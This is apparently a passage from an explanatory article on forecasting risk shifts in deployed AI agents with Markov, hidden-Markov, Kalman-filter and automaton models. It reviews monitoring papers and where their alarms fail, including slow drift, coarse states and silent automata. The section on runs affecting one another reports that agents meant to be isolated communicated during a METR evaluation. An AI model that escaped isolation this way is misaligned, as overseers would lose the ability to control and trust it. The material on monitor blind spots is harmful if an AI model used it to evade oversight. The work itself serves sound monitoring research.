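$$\text{BaR}_t = \tilde H_t\,\bigl(1 + D_{\text{KL}}(b_t\,\|\,b_{t-1})\bigr)\,\text{CVaR}_{0.95,t}$$

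$\tilde H_t$ is the *entropy* of the belief, a measure of uncertainty. For $K$ regimes it is

$$\tilde H_t = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_s b_t(s)\log b_t(s)$$

which is 1 when all regimes are equally likely and 0 when the filter is certain. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the belief has moved since yesterday, and is 0 if it hasn't moved. CVaR is the average loss on the worst 5% of days in a 60-day window, which is about three days.

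Because the score is a product, it is zero whenever the entropy is zero. The table shows invented beliefs that haven't changed since the day before. The first row uses the average tail loss from the trial, and the others use the highest. Any probability not assigned to the crisis is split equally among the other regimes.

| Belief | Entropy | Tail loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four regimes at 25% | 1.00 | 1.48% | 1.48% |
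| Crisis at 50% | 0.90 | 3.27% | 2.93% |
| Crisis at 90% | 0.31 | 3.27% | 1.03% |
| Crisis at 99% | 0.05 | 3.27% | 0.16% |
| Crisis at 100% | 0 | 3.27% | 0 |

So a market that is certainly in crisis scores lower than a fairly calm one for which the filter has no information. This didn't happen in the trial, where the crisis probability never exceeded 53.7%.

Dixon intends the score to measure the risk of acting on a doubtful belief, not the danger of the market itself. But the paper warns that a confident agent with a wrong model can be very risky, and such an agent would score close to zero. An operator who used the score to set permissions would loosen them just as the evidence of danger became conclusive. It's safer to forecast harm by averaging the harm rates of the states, as in the two-state example, and to report the entropy separately.

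The paper then multiplies the score by $1-\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the share of incidents that safeguards prevent. If human approval cuts unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, $\kappa$ is 0.8. This estimate assumes that use of the agent stayed constant. If use halved, the 20 incidents would correspond to 40 at the old level of use, and $\kappa$ would be 0.6.

### Forecasts that depend on what the operator does

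Tightening an agent's permissions should change the chance that an elevated spell continues. An *input-output hidden Markov model*, which Yoshua Bengio and Paolo Frasconi introduced in the mid-1990s, captures this effect by making the transition probabilities depend on an input. The regression for software updates in the last section is a simple case. In this section, the operator or the AI system chooses the input.

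Suppose that tighter permissions halve the daily onset rate of the two-state deployment from 0.02 to 0.01 and triple the recovery rate from 0.10 to 0.30. If the deployment is certainly elevated today, its chance of being elevated on day 7 depends on the plan:

| Plan for the week | Chance of being elevated on day 7 |
|---|---|
| Leave permissions alone | 51% |
| Tighten for three days | 28% |
| Tighten for all seven days | 10% |

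All three are correct forecasts for the same deployment on the same day, so a forecast needs to state which actions it assumes.

A *partially observed Markov decision process* adds a cost for each combination of state and action, and a rule that chooses the action from the current belief. Suppose each harmful session costs \$500 and a day of tighter permissions costs \$1,000 in lost work. At 20,000 sessions a day, an elevated day then costs \$4,000 more than an ordinary one. Tightening permissions today lowers the chance of an elevated day tomorrow by at most 20 percentage points, which saves at most \$800 tomorrow, so an operator who looked only one day ahead would never tighten them.

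But elevated days tend to come in runs. Under normal permissions, the effect of one day's tightening fades by only 12% a day, so the total benefit is about 8.3 times the first day's. A day of tightening is then worthwhile once the chance that the deployment is elevated exceeds about 10.5%.

Dixon describes an AI agent as a decision process of this kind, but the trial used a single fixed transition matrix, so it provides no evidence about how actions change transitions. Estimating those effects is harder than estimating ordinary transition rates because the same few transitions have to be divided among the actions. In the earlier record with 30 elevated days and three recoveries, if the operator had tightened permissions on ten of those days, only those ten could be used to estimate the recovery rate under tighter permissions. Operators also tend to intervene when they already expect trouble,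 which distorts comparisons between days with and without an intervention.

### Candidly's model of conversations

*How Candidly Built State-Aware Agent Harnesses with LangSmith* (Levine and Hendershott, 2026) describes an input-output model in a commercial product. Candidly provides financial guidance through employers, and its chatbot, Cait, answers questions about debt and savings. Both authors work for Candidly, and they wrote the piece as a guest post for the blog of the company that sells the LangSmith monitoring platform, so it isn't an independent evaluation.

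The time step is one turn of a conversation. The signals come from the user and include message length and the share of capital letters. The inputs are features of Cait's replies, such as whether they stay on topic. The team fitted the model to thousands of conversations with expectation-maximisation and chose four states:

| State | Share of turns | Typical conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 53% | Specific exchanges of moderate length |
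| Detailed | 7% | Long messages with financial details |
| Guided | 17% | Short replies, with Cait doing most of the explaining |
| Disengaging | 23% | Short messages that have little in common with Cait's replies |

About 78% of conversations reached a resolution in the most engaged state, compared with 30% in the disengaging state. Cait's behaviour also had different associations in different states. Staying on topic was associated with engaged users remaining engaged, but also with disengaging users remaining disengaged. A model that ignored the state would average these associations and might find none. An operator could face a similar problem if asking for human approval helped in one regime but delayed a necessary fix in another.

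Levine and Hendershott measured engagement and resolution, not harm. Their most impressive accuracy figure, an AUC of 0.90, comes from a separate model that told resolved conversations from abandoned ones. Given one conversation of each kind, it would rank the resolved one higher 90% of the time. But the model classified conversations that had already ended, and some of the outcome labels came from rules about frustration or a failure to reply, which overlap with the features it used. The labels agreed with human judgement in 92.3% of cases, which supports the labels but does not measure how well the hidden Markov model predicts the next state.

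The post also claims that a policy based on the model cuts the share of disengaging turns from 23% to 11%. This appears to be the model's own projection. The post acknowledges that Cait's past replies depended on how the conversation was going, so the fitted model can't establish what the replies caused. It describes a randomised experiment that could, but reports no results from it.

The account shows that such a model can run fast enough to influence the next reply. But adapting it to predict harm would require far more data, because resolution is common, whereas only one to five in 10,000 sessions would be harmful at the rates in the two-state example.

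### From regimes to a continuous state

A deployment can also deteriorate gradually, for instance as its reference documents go out of date. Two regimes represent this poorly because the model has to place the change on a particular day. In a *continuous-state model*, the hidden state is a number that can move a little at every step:

$$z_{t+1} = a\,z_t + b + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $a$ sets how much of the present level carries over, $b$ is a constant push in one direction and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. If the noise and the measurement errors follow normal distributions, the *Kalman filter* does the same job as the filter for an HMM. It predicts the next state $\tilde m_t$, then moves the estimate part of the way towards the new signal $y_t$:

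$$m_t = \tilde m_t + k_t\,(y_t - \tilde m_t), \qquad k_t = \frac{\tilde v_t}{\tilde v_t + \omega}$$

$\tilde v_t$ is the variance of the prediction and $\omega$ is the variance of the measurement error. If the prediction is 2 with variance 1, and the signal is 5 with variance 3, then $k_t$ is 0.25 and the new estimate is 2.75.

Banerjee and Raju combine several such states in CENTRY. The coefficient $a$ determines whether a state is fast or slow. A disturbance halves in one step when $a = 0.5$ and in about 23 steps when $a = 0.97$. Fast and slow states can separate ordinary interaction from lasting risk only if the two have different time scales. A burst of attacks that lasts a month could look like a fault in the data.

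### CENTRY's cycle

CENTRY repeats four operations at every interaction. Banerjee and Raju illustrate them with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines:

1. *Predict.* The model gives probabilities for the next input and response. For a question about taking two medicines together, it expects a cautious answer with 96% probability.
2. *Surprise.* The assistant instead gives a confident answer, with no source, that no special monitoring is needed. The surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability of that kind of answer, or −ln 0.04 = 3.22. This exceeds the threshold of 2.5, so CENTRY flags the answer for investigation.
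3. *Explain.* The model infers which hidden states could account for the behaviour. It gives a 97.7% probability that data risk is elevated, compared with 1.1% for hardware and 3.6% for the AI model. CENTRY responds by switching off a poorly documented source and requiring two approved sources to agree before the assistant can answer confidently.
4. *Learn.* CENTRY updates the model and its rule for choosing interventions, then makes the next prediction.

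Banerjee and Raju chose all the numbers in the example for illustration, and they say they have not yet tested CENTRY on large-scale systems or benchmark datasets. The forecast that the intervention will reduce the data rating from 97.7% to about 2% assumes a push of −0.55 on the hidden state. Without that push, the same calculation gives 78%.

They also stress that surprise isn't a measure of risk, since unusual behaviour can be harmless and harmful behaviour can be routine. Continual learning could make surprise even less reliable as a warning, because if an assistant's answers deteriorate slowly, the model may learn to predict bad answers and surprise will stay low.

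### Two guarantees and their assumptions

Banerjee and Raju prove 28 theorems about CENTRY, each under stated assumptions. One gives a lower bound on the probability that all three component risks stay within their limits for $T$ steps. It divides the failure probability the operator permits, $\delta$, among the components and steps. If the true probability of each violation is within its share, all three risks stay within their limits for the whole period with probability at least $1-\delta$.

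Splitting a 5% failure probability over 30 days equally gives each component 0.05/90, or about 0.056%, per day. CENTRY must find interventions that keep its estimated probabilities below this, with a margin for error in the estimates. Even if violations were independent and visible, an operator would need about 5,400 days (nearly 15 years) without one to be 95% confident that the daily probability was below 0.056%. The theorem's guarantee is therefore useful if the probabilities are accurate, but an operator has no practical way to confirm that they are accurate enough.

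Another theorem limits the average delay before CENTRY detects a lasting rise in risk. Let $z^*$ be the level towards which the hidden state is now moving, $\bar b$ the alarm threshold, $\mu_0$ the estimate when the rise begins and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise in the estimate. Then

$$\text{average delay} \le \frac{z^*-\mu_0}{(1-a)(z^*-\bar b)-\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}}$$

provided that the denominator is positive. With $a = 0.9$, a starting estimate of 0, a threshold of 0.5, a new level of 1 and $\sigma = 0.02$, the limit is about 29 steps. Without noise the estimate would cross the threshold in 7, so the limit is loose. With $\sigma = 0.07$ the denominator is negative and the theorem gives no limit at all.

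The more serious restriction is that the filter must be given the new value of $b$, the push on the hidden state, as soon as it changes. In a real deployment, most of the difficulty is discovering that something has changed. The theorem bounds only how long the estimate takes to reach the threshold once the filter has this value, so it doesn't guarantee that CENTRY will detect an unexpected attack within 29 steps.

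### When exponential smoothing beat a Kalman filter

*ADE-PRF* (2026) tested continuous forecasts on working AI agents. Its "Trust Margin" combines 20 signals, including response times, repeated errors and the consistency of outputs, into a health score from 0 to 100. Six agent profiles ran on one platform for 15 days, during which the score ranged from 53.8 to 93.0. The system forecast the score eight hours ahead and later compared 280,579 forecast records with the actual values.

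Exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent values more weight, beat the Kalman filter in every evaluation window. Its average absolute error over eight hours was 1.228 points, compared with 1.595 for an ensemble that included the Kalman filter. *ADE-PRF* attributes the difference to the Kalman filter's assumption that the score is stable, which led it to forecast steady or rising health when the score was usually falling. About three quarters of the ensemble's forecasts were too high. The paper defends this bias as a way to avoid alarming operators, although a warning system is supposed to alert them when health is falling.

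The result suggests that an operator should try exponential smoothing before building something like CENTRY. It doesn't show that exponential smoothing is better in general. The simplest version of exponential smoothing is itself a Kalman filter, with $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and a fixed value of $k$, so the comparison is between different assumptions about how the score moves. A Kalman filter with a downward trend might have done better.

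The other accuracy figures are hard to interpret without baselines. Exponential smoothing predicted the direction of change correctly 76.8% of the time, but the score fell in 76.8% of cases, so always predicting a fall would have done equally well. The paper reports that 99.65% of forecasts were within 10 points of the actual score. In its controlled tests, however, five kinds of deliberate fault lowered the score by 6.8 to 18.2 points, so a forecast that completely missed the mildest fault could still count as accurate. Even the error of 1.228 points is hard to judge without knowing how much the score normally moves in eight hours. If it normally moves by about one point, a persistence forecast would be slightly better.

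The number of records also makes the test look larger than it was. Fifteen days contain only 45 separate eight-hour periods, or 270 across six profiles, and these aren't independent, because five profiles declined almost together in one incident. *ADE-PRF* identified only two episodes of degradation, so it provides very little evidence about forecasting the next one. It also checked its forecasts against later values of the same health score, which can fall without anyone coming to harm.

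## How well deployment behaviour fits the Markov assumptions

The Markov assumption is that the past adds nothing to a forecast once we know the present state. A seven-day forecast from a hidden Markov model also relies on five other premises:

- transition probabilities stay constant
- the time spent in a state follows a geometric distribution, so an old spell is no closer to its end than a new one
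- signals on different days are independent, given the state
- the list of states is complete
- separate runs do not affect one another

If the Markov assumption holds and the transition probabilities are constant, the time a deployment stays at one risk level follows a geometric distribution. An analyst can test this separately, using only a list of how long each stay lasted. No real deployment meets all six premises exactly, so the important questions are how much each violation changes the forecast and whether an operator has enough data to detect it.

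### Whether the past adds anything

A language-model agent chooses its next action based on its context, which usually contains most of the run so far. If the state included the whole context, the next action would depend on nothing else in the run, but no two runs would share a state, so there would be no repeated transitions to count. Five risk levels summarise that context, and the Markov assumption holds only if the summary keeps everything that helps predict the next level.

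An agent's behaviour can depend on past states even when its environment is Markov. In *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?* (2026), researchers trained a language model on stock-exchange orders simulated so that only the current state of the order book affected the next order. When they gave the model two histories that led to the same state, it assigned a particular buy order a 27.8% chance after one and 0.2% after the other. The total variation distance between the two forecasts was 0.385, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). An operator could run the same test in a sandbox by repeatedly bringing an agent to one state by two different routes and comparing what it does next.

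Most of the influence on a chatbot's next turn seems to come from its latest one. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) compared conversations in which a chatbot had shown some behaviour in each of its last $k$ turns with conversations in which the behaviour was missing only from the earliest of those turns. The effect of that earliest turn on the chatbot's next turn was largest for $k=1$ and fell sharply for $k=2$ and $k=3$. The paper still recommends looking at several turns.

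Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the assumption on their simulated office and programming runs by comparing chains with longer memories. A second-order chain predicts the next risk level from the current and previous levels, and a third-order chain also uses the level before that.

| Chain | Next level predicted correctly | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 75.3% | −0.631 |
| Second-order | 81.6% | −0.546 |
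| Third-order | 83.6% | −0.494 |

The chains gave the actual next level a typical probability of 53%, 58% and 61%, assuming the log-likelihoods are averages per step in natural logarithms. A chi-squared test rejected the first-order chain at p < 0.001. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept it because they consider the gains modest and their second-order monitor performed identically. But the identical scores are weak evidence, since the task category alone probably determined which runs the monitor flagged.

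The gains from a longer memory also look less modest when compared with the first-order chain's errors. That chain always predicts the current level, so it is right on the 75.3% of steps where the level stays the same and wrong on the 24.7% where it shifts. A chain with a longer memory can be more accurate only by predicting some of those shifts correctly. The second-order chain gained 6.3 points, so it must have got at least a quarter of the shifts right, and the third-order chain must have got at least a third.

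That calculation assumes all three chains predicted the same steps, which the paper doesn't confirm. A second-order chain has no previous level to use for the first move of a run. First moves probably start from the safe level, where a change is unusually likely. Leaving them out would raise the persistence forecast's accuracy to about 78%, which would account for almost half of the second-order gain.

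### Three tests of memory

With thousands of transitions, a chi-squared test will reject a Markov chain for deviations too small to matter. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* instead compares the AIC scores of the first-order and second-order chains and selects the chain with the lower score.

For Dhodapkar and Pishori's runs, a log-likelihood gain of 0.085 per step would total about 202 over the 2,375 training transitions. A full second-order chain on five levels has 80 more parameters than a first-order chain, so its score is lower by about 244 (2 × 202 − 2 × 80), and the first-order chain fails this test as well.

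The same pipeline has a second check, which compares the finish times of successful runs with the chain's predictions. This timing check passed all 15 simulated data sets with second-order memory, while the AIC check rejected all 15. Both checks passed all 30 data sets without such memory. A chain can therefore predict overall finish times accurately and still be wrong about a particular run whose last few steps we know, which is the forecast that matters for a monitor.

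Another test checks the multi-step forecast directly. If a chain is first-order with constant probabilities, squaring its one-step matrix should give the observed frequencies of moves over two steps (the *Chapman–Kolmogorov relation*). *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to the written reasoning of language models, treating each sentence as a time step and inferring the regimes from the models' internal activations. In models trained for reasoning, the regimes satisfied the relation more closely than shuffled sequences did, and the first-order chain scored better on BIC in most runs.

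This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Harrasse and colleagues inferred the regimes with a method that already assumes a first-order chain, which may have smoothed away any longer memory. Doing better than a shuffled sequence also doesn't rule out longer memory. And the regimes correspond to stages of reasoning, so the result doesn't carry over to risk levels. The test is still useful for forecasting, though. An operator with enough history can compare the seven-day transition matrix $P^7$ with how often deployments in each state were in each other state a week later.

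### How merged states and mixed tasks create memory

A Markov process can still fail all these tests if the analyst's states are too coarse. Suppose an attacker first looks for a password, with probability 0.5 of finding it at each step, and then leaks data with probability 0.5 at each step. Each stage has no memory, but the monitor labels both of them "elevated".

Now take a different case with no attacker. Half of the runs at some risk level are server repairs with a 1% chance of a leak per step, and the other half are client emails with a 30% chance. Again, neither kind of run has any memory. The table shows the chance of a leak at the next step:

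| Steps at this level without a leak | Two-stage attack | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 15.5% |
| 1 | 25% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 33% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 42% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 45% | 1.9% |

Risk rises with time in the attack because the attacker has probably reached the second stage by then, and it falls in the mixture because most of the surviving runs are repairs. A first-order chain cannot represent either pattern. If fitted to the attack, it would give a 25% chance of a leak at every step, and therefore a 44% chance within two steps of entering the level, instead of the correct 25%.

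For the attack, a second-order chain fixes most of the problem, since it separates runs that have just entered the state (0%) from those that were already in it (33% on average). For mixed tasks, recording the task type solves the problem at once, while a longer memory helps only slowly because one quiet step is weak evidence about the type of task.

This matters for the order test above, because Dhodapkar and Pishori report one set of results for four very different categories of task. The memory they found could come from the agent or from mixing the categories. Repeating the test within each category would help separate these explanations, but they don't report doing so.

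Predictability is a poor criterion for choosing states, because a chain with only one state would predict the next state perfectly but could never show a change in risk. When Dhodapkar and Pishori removed data exposure from their state, accuracy on the test runs rose from 74.0% to 80.9%, but the rules could no longer distinguish running code on public data from running code with stolen passwords.

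*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), the later version of Pro2Guard, warns that coarse states can bias the risk estimates in this way, and that its guarantee on sample size doesn't cover the problem. Collecting more runs makes the estimated transition rates more precise but doesn't correct the states they are based on.

### How much warning survives in a few states

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse predictions become when the predictor has only a few states. They used recorded runs from four agent benchmarks, which include web browsing, customer service and command-line work, with 39 underlying language models. They compared a recurrent neural network, which updates a long list of numbers after every step, with a *finite automaton*, which moves between a small number of states according to the latest event. They built the automaton by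 merging histories that had led to similar failure rates. The automata had between 5.0 and 32.3 states on average, depending on the benchmark and the horizon.

Both predictors estimate the chance that a run will fail within a given number of steps. Huang and colleagues scored them by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every moment shortly before a failure ranks above every other moment. A random ranking scores the base rate. On average, the automata kept 90.9% of the network's score. For a horizon of three steps, the results were:

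| Benchmark | Network | Automaton | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.836 | 0.776 | 93% |
| τ²-Bench | 0.699 | 0.638 | 91% |
| SkillsBench | 0.591 | 0.506 | 86% |
| TerminalBench | 0.556 | 0.398 | 72% |

The percentages somewhat overstate the automata's performance, because a random ranking would get part of each score. This matters most at long horizons, where more of the moments count as failures.

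Alarms degraded much more than rankings. Huang and colleagues set each alarm threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger it. On SkillsBench, at a horizon of three steps, the network caught 74% of failed runs and the automaton caught 39%. At eight steps, the network caught 55% and the automaton 16%. At 24 steps and beyond, the network still caught more than half, but the automaton raised no alarms.

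The automata stayed silent at some settings because even an alarm set to their riskiest state would have flagged more than the limit of 10% of successful runs. At those settings, between 13% and 18% of successful runs passed through that state on average, and no stricter threshold was available. The network's highest score in a run took about a thousand different values, while the automaton's took between 9 and 13. A chain with five risk levels has the same limitation, because its operator can choose from at most five thresholds.

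Adding more states didn't fix this. Huang and colleagues also trained automata directly on the runs, with limits of 8, 16, 32 and 64 states, and 25 of the 48 automata never raised an alarm. The exception was τ²-Bench, where the 16-state version caught 84% of failed runs and raised false alarms on 9% of successful ones. So a few states can be enough for a usable alarm, but an operator has to check this for each deployment.

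Tracking the right fact about an agent's past actions can help more than adding states. In one τ²-Bench automaton, a single state had a 13.8% risk of failure within three steps. Huang and colleagues split visits to that state using the rule that an agent should read data between any two changes it makes. The risk was 9.8% if the agent had followed the rule and was ready for another change, 15.8% if it still had to read something first, and 30.8% if it had broken the rule. Adding this fact to the states raised the automaton's score from 0.457 to 0.510.

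Accounting for the order of events often did not improve forecasts. Given the same descriptions of each step, a network that processed the steps in sequence beat one that averaged them in only 11 of 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon, mostly at horizons under ten steps. This suggests that states built from running summaries, such as the most sensitive data an agent has read so far, may work well.

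All these results concern failed tasks, not harm. Huang and colleagues haven't measured performance on unseen tasks or agents, where a short list of states could lose more information.

### How long a spell lasts

In the two-state deployment, an elevated spell has the same 10% chance of ending every day, but real spells often have a typical length. If engineers fix most faults in the next weekly release, few spells will end on the first day or continue for a month.

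A simple test is to compare the standard deviation of the spell lengths with their average. In a geometric distribution the two are nearly equal, so if the average is 10 days, the standard deviation is about 9.5. A much smaller standard deviation means that spells tend to last about the same time, and a larger one suggests a mixture of short and long spells. With only three spells on record, as in the earlier example, the test has almost no power.

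A *semi-Markov model* replaces the constant chance of leaving with a separate distribution of spell lengths for each state. A cheaper repair divides the elevated state into two stages in a row, each with a 20% chance of moving on per day. The average spell still lasts 10 days and the model needs no additional rates, but the forecast now depends on the age of the spell:

| Age of the elevated spell | Chance that it ends within 7 days, one stage | Chance that it ends within 7 days, two stages |
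|---|---|---|
| Just begun | 52% | 42% |
| 10 days | 52% | 69% |

The difference is large enough to affect a decision about staffing or permissions. But the analyst has to choose the number of stages, and a handful of spells is too little data to tell whether two stages is right.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues include elapsed time for a different purpose, which is to track deadlines. One of their traffic rules requires a car to start moving within 10 seconds when the light turns green and the road is clear. Their monitor therefore adds a countdown to the state, so a car with one second left is in a different state from a car with nine. The countdown tracks the deadline correctly and, because it follows a fixed rule, adds no probabilities to estimate. However, the chance that the car moves off is still the same at every value of the countdown, so the model can't represent a car that becomes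 more likely to move the longer it waits.

### Model updates and other changes in the rates

An onset rate of 0.02 a day is useful only if last month's rate still applies next week. Model updates are the most obvious reason it might not. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. An operator who adopted each version on its release day would have had 60 days of records for Opus 5. At 0.02 onsets a day, a version used for 60 days would have about one onset on average, and roughly 30% of such versions would have none.

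An operator therefore can't tell from the onsets whether an update changed the rate. Suppose the operator expects one onset per version and treats four or more as a sign of change. This rule would give a false alarm for about 2% of versions, and it would detect a doubling of the rate only 14% of the time.

A sandbox can provide far more data. The operator can run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare their transition matrices. Dhodapkar and Pishori made a small comparison of this kind between two language models, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. The chance of moving from mild to violated was 11.9% for Sonnet and 11.6% for Haiku. These figures are close, but the Haiku figure is imprecise because it comes from only 19 runs of about seven steps each. If about 40 of those steps started from the mild level, the 95% interval for the Haiku figure is roughly 5% to 25%.

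In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built automata that have one state for each type of activity, such as searching or editing, and record which activities can follow which. This structure was stable across four language models on τ²-Bench, where one automaton built from all their runs could completely reproduce the runs of each model. They conclude that the software around a model shapes this structure more than the model does.

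If so, an operator can probably keep the same states after an update, but not necessarily the same probabilities. For example, if one version emails customer data in 1% of runs and the next does so in 10%, both fit the same automaton.

After an update, the analyst can use the old version's records, at reduced weight, as a prior for the new version. Suppose the old version had three onsets in 150 ordinary days and the new one has had none in 40. Pooling all the records at full weight assumes that the update changed nothing, and gives 3/190, or 1.6% a day. Counting the old records at one third of their weight gives 1/90, or 1.1% a day. The weight should fall towards zero if the change looks permanent, as the rise in deepfake incidents may be.

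Transition probabilities can also change within a run. An agent that writes to clients usually sends its email near the end, so the same risk level is more dangerous at step eight than at step two. An analyst can check for this by estimating one matrix from the first half of each run and another from the second half. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends splitting the record before pooling the counts if the two matrices differ. The analyst could also make the transition probabilities depend on progress through the task.

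### Signals that repeat themselves

The earlier figure of 91.1% after two alarms is too high if one customer's harmless workload can set off both. Suppose such customers usually come back the next day, so the chance of an alarm on an ordinary day rises from 5% to 30% when there was an alarm the day before. A second alarm then multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.30, or about 1.3, instead of 8, and the probability after two alarms is 63%.

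It is hard to test whether alarms on different days are independent within a regime, because a cluster of alarms is also the model's main evidence for an elevated regime. The analyst needs a period that reviewers have independently confirmed as ordinary. If alarms are independent, a daily alarm rate of 5% should produce seven or eight alarms in 150 such days, and an average of 0.4 pairs of alarms on consecutive days. Three or more pairs would occur less than 1% of the time.

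One repair is to let the chance of an alarm depend on yesterday's alarm as well as on today's state, as Hamilton's model lets one good quarter follow another without a change of regime. Another is for the operator to count customers flagged for the first time instead of days with flags, so that a returning customer adds nothing after the first day. The second approach is easier to explain and adds no rates to estimate, but it could hide a single attacker who returns every day.

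### States missing from the list

A deployment can enter a state that the model does not include. For example, an operator might connect a new payment tool, or attackers might find a method that leaves a different pattern of flags.

When the log determines the state, an analyst can see gaps in the list of states. Cho and colleagues found that the number of states kept growing as they added runs of a coding agent, even though the automaton could follow nearly every step early on. The states added late were rare activities, which matter little for describing typical behaviour but could matter a great deal for risk.

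Cho and colleagues also derive how many runs it takes to see everything at least once. If there are $r$ possible transitions, each appears in a run with probability at least $p$, and the acceptable chance of missing one is $\delta$, then the number of runs $N$ must satisfy

$$N \ge \frac{1}{p}\ln\!\left(\frac{r}{\delta}\right)$$

If each of 51 transitions appears in at least 1% of runs, 693 runs are enough to keep the chance of missing any of them to 5%. If the rarest transition appears in only one run in 10,000, the figure rises to about 69,300. The method deletes any transition that occurs only once in the data, unless it is the only way out of its state. This keeps the automaton compact, but building a risk model the same way could delete the only record of a leak.

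The *Good–Turing estimate* is a quick way to check how complete the list is. The chance that the next step is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of steps. If 12 kinds have appeared exactly once in 3,000 steps, the chance is 0.4% per step, or about 3% for a run of eight steps. The estimate assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, so it doesn't cover the new payment tool. The safest way to handle new kinds of step is to add an "unknown" state that sends the run to a reviewer.

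Missing hidden states are harder to notice, because the filter's probabilities always sum to 1 over the states it has. Suppose a new kind of attack sets off the alarm on 95% of days. The two-state filter would settle at a 98% probability of the elevated state. Yet even from that point, the probability of ten more alarms in a row under the model is only about 1 in 27,000. An operator should therefore track how probable the signals were under the model, as well as which state fits them best. If the signals remain improbable, the model needs another state or new signal probabilities.

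### Runs that affect one another

Most of the calculations so far treat each run as an independent draw from the same chain. Runs can depend on one another because they share a cause or because one influences another, and each kind of dependence needs a different correction.

If a deployment has 100 independent runs a day, each with a 1% chance of a violation, 63% of days have at least one violation. If all violations instead happen on one day in ten, when a faulty document in the shared knowledge base raises every run's chance to 10%, the average is still one violation a day. But only 10% of days have any, and those days have about ten each. An operator who planned for one or two violations at a time would not have enough reviewers on those days.

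*Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests a test for shared causes. Let $p(\xi)$ be the chance that a run succeeds when the shared condition is $\xi$, and let $R$ be its average. The chance that $k$ runs under the same condition all succeed is then

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[p(\xi)^k\right] \ge R^k$$

For two or more runs, the two sides are equal only if the condition makes no difference. If groups of $k$ runs succeed together more often than $R^k$ predicts, the runs in a group probably share a cause. The same comparison works for violations. In the example, two runs on the same day both violate with probability 0.1%, ten times the 0.01% that independence implies. Adding a state for the day, shared by all of that day's runs, accounts for this dependence.

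Cho and colleagues estimate that dependence between runs increased the number of runs they needed by only about 11% on average. But their runs came from public datasets, and a live deployment may give agents more ways to affect one another, such as a shared memory or code repository.

Direct influence between runs is harder to model. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another during an evaluation. A chain fitted to separate runs cannot represent this. If each compromised run compromises $m$ others on average, and $m$ is below 1, one initial case leads to an average of $1/(1-m)$ cases in total. That is 2 cases when $m$ is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. Once $m$ reaches 1, only the number of running agents limits the expected total.

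A model can account for problems spreading between runs by making each run's transition probabilities depend on how many other runs are already in a worse state. To estimate that effect, the operator needs logs of which agents exchanged messages or used the same files. Without those logs, the operator may not be able to tell a spreading problem from a shared fault, since both can produce the same cluster of violations. Cutting the connections between agents would stop only the spreading problem.

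## Scoring a forecast of a risk shift

A model with false assumptions may still forecast well enough to be useful. True assumptions don't guarantee good forecasts either, because the model's rates may have been estimated from only three onsets. To find out how well a model forecasts, an operator has to record its forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, then compare their scores with those of a simpler method.

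### What to write down in advance

A testable forecast of a risk shift fixes the event, the horizon, the population and the time of issue, so that nobody can adjust them later to suit the result. The statement "risk may rise next week" is too vague to score. A testable version might give, for each customer deployment running at 09:00 on Monday, the probability that reviewers will confirm at least six harmful sessions on any one day before the following Monday.

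The event has to be observable, which the elevated state is not. An analyst who scores the forecast against the model's own estimate of the state is checking the model against itself. The horizon has to distinguish "on day 7" from "by day 7", which are different events with probabilities of 9.9% and 13.2% in the two-state deployment. The population has to include deployments that shut down during the week, since trouble is a common reason for shutting down. The forecaster may use only records that were available when the forecast was issued. For example, a forecast issued three weeks ago can't use an incident from last month that was first reported yesterday.

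### Testing on later data

In the standard design, called a *rolling origin*, the analyst fits the model to the records up to some date, issues a forecast, moves the date forward, then refits and forecasts again. Bessec and Bouabdallah (2005), in *What Causes the Forecasting Failure of Markov-Switching Models?*, used series of 200 observations, issued the first forecast after 160 and re-estimated the model at every step. Refitting exposes the forecasts to the same estimation errors an operator would face.

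A random split of days into training and test sets is unsuitable because neighbouring days often belong to the same period of elevated risk, so Wednesday is hardly a new case if Tuesday is in the training set.

Using smoothed state estimates is a less obvious way to leak future data into a forecast. In the earlier sequence of an alarm, a quiet day and another alarm, the filtered estimate of 45% for the quiet day gives a forecast of 41% for the next day. The smoothed estimate of 84% would give 76%, but that figure is partly based on the alarm from the day being forecast.

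A weaker form of the same leak occurs if the analyst runs a proper filter with transition rates estimated from the whole record, or picks the number of states or the alarm threshold after looking at the test period. In *Learning from Change*, Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) avoided the threshold problem when they forecast which IT changes at the bank ING would cause serious incidents. They trained their models on eight months of data, chose the thresholds on the next two months and tested on the last two. In a further test, they retrained their best model daily, as the bank would in practice.

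An out-of-sample test also has to score the forecast itself. The out-of-sample table in *Belief at Risk* lists a portfolio's returns and losses, but a portfolio can make money even when the forecast probabilities are badly wrong.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Let $p$ be the stated probability and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *Brier score* is the squared error, and the *logarithmic score* is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

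$$\text{Brier} = (p-y)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Log} = -\log\left|1-y-p\right|$$

Lower is better for both. Both are *proper*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. For the Brier score, if the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is zero only when $p=q$. The table shows expected scores for an event with a true probability of 30%. The last column uses absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule.

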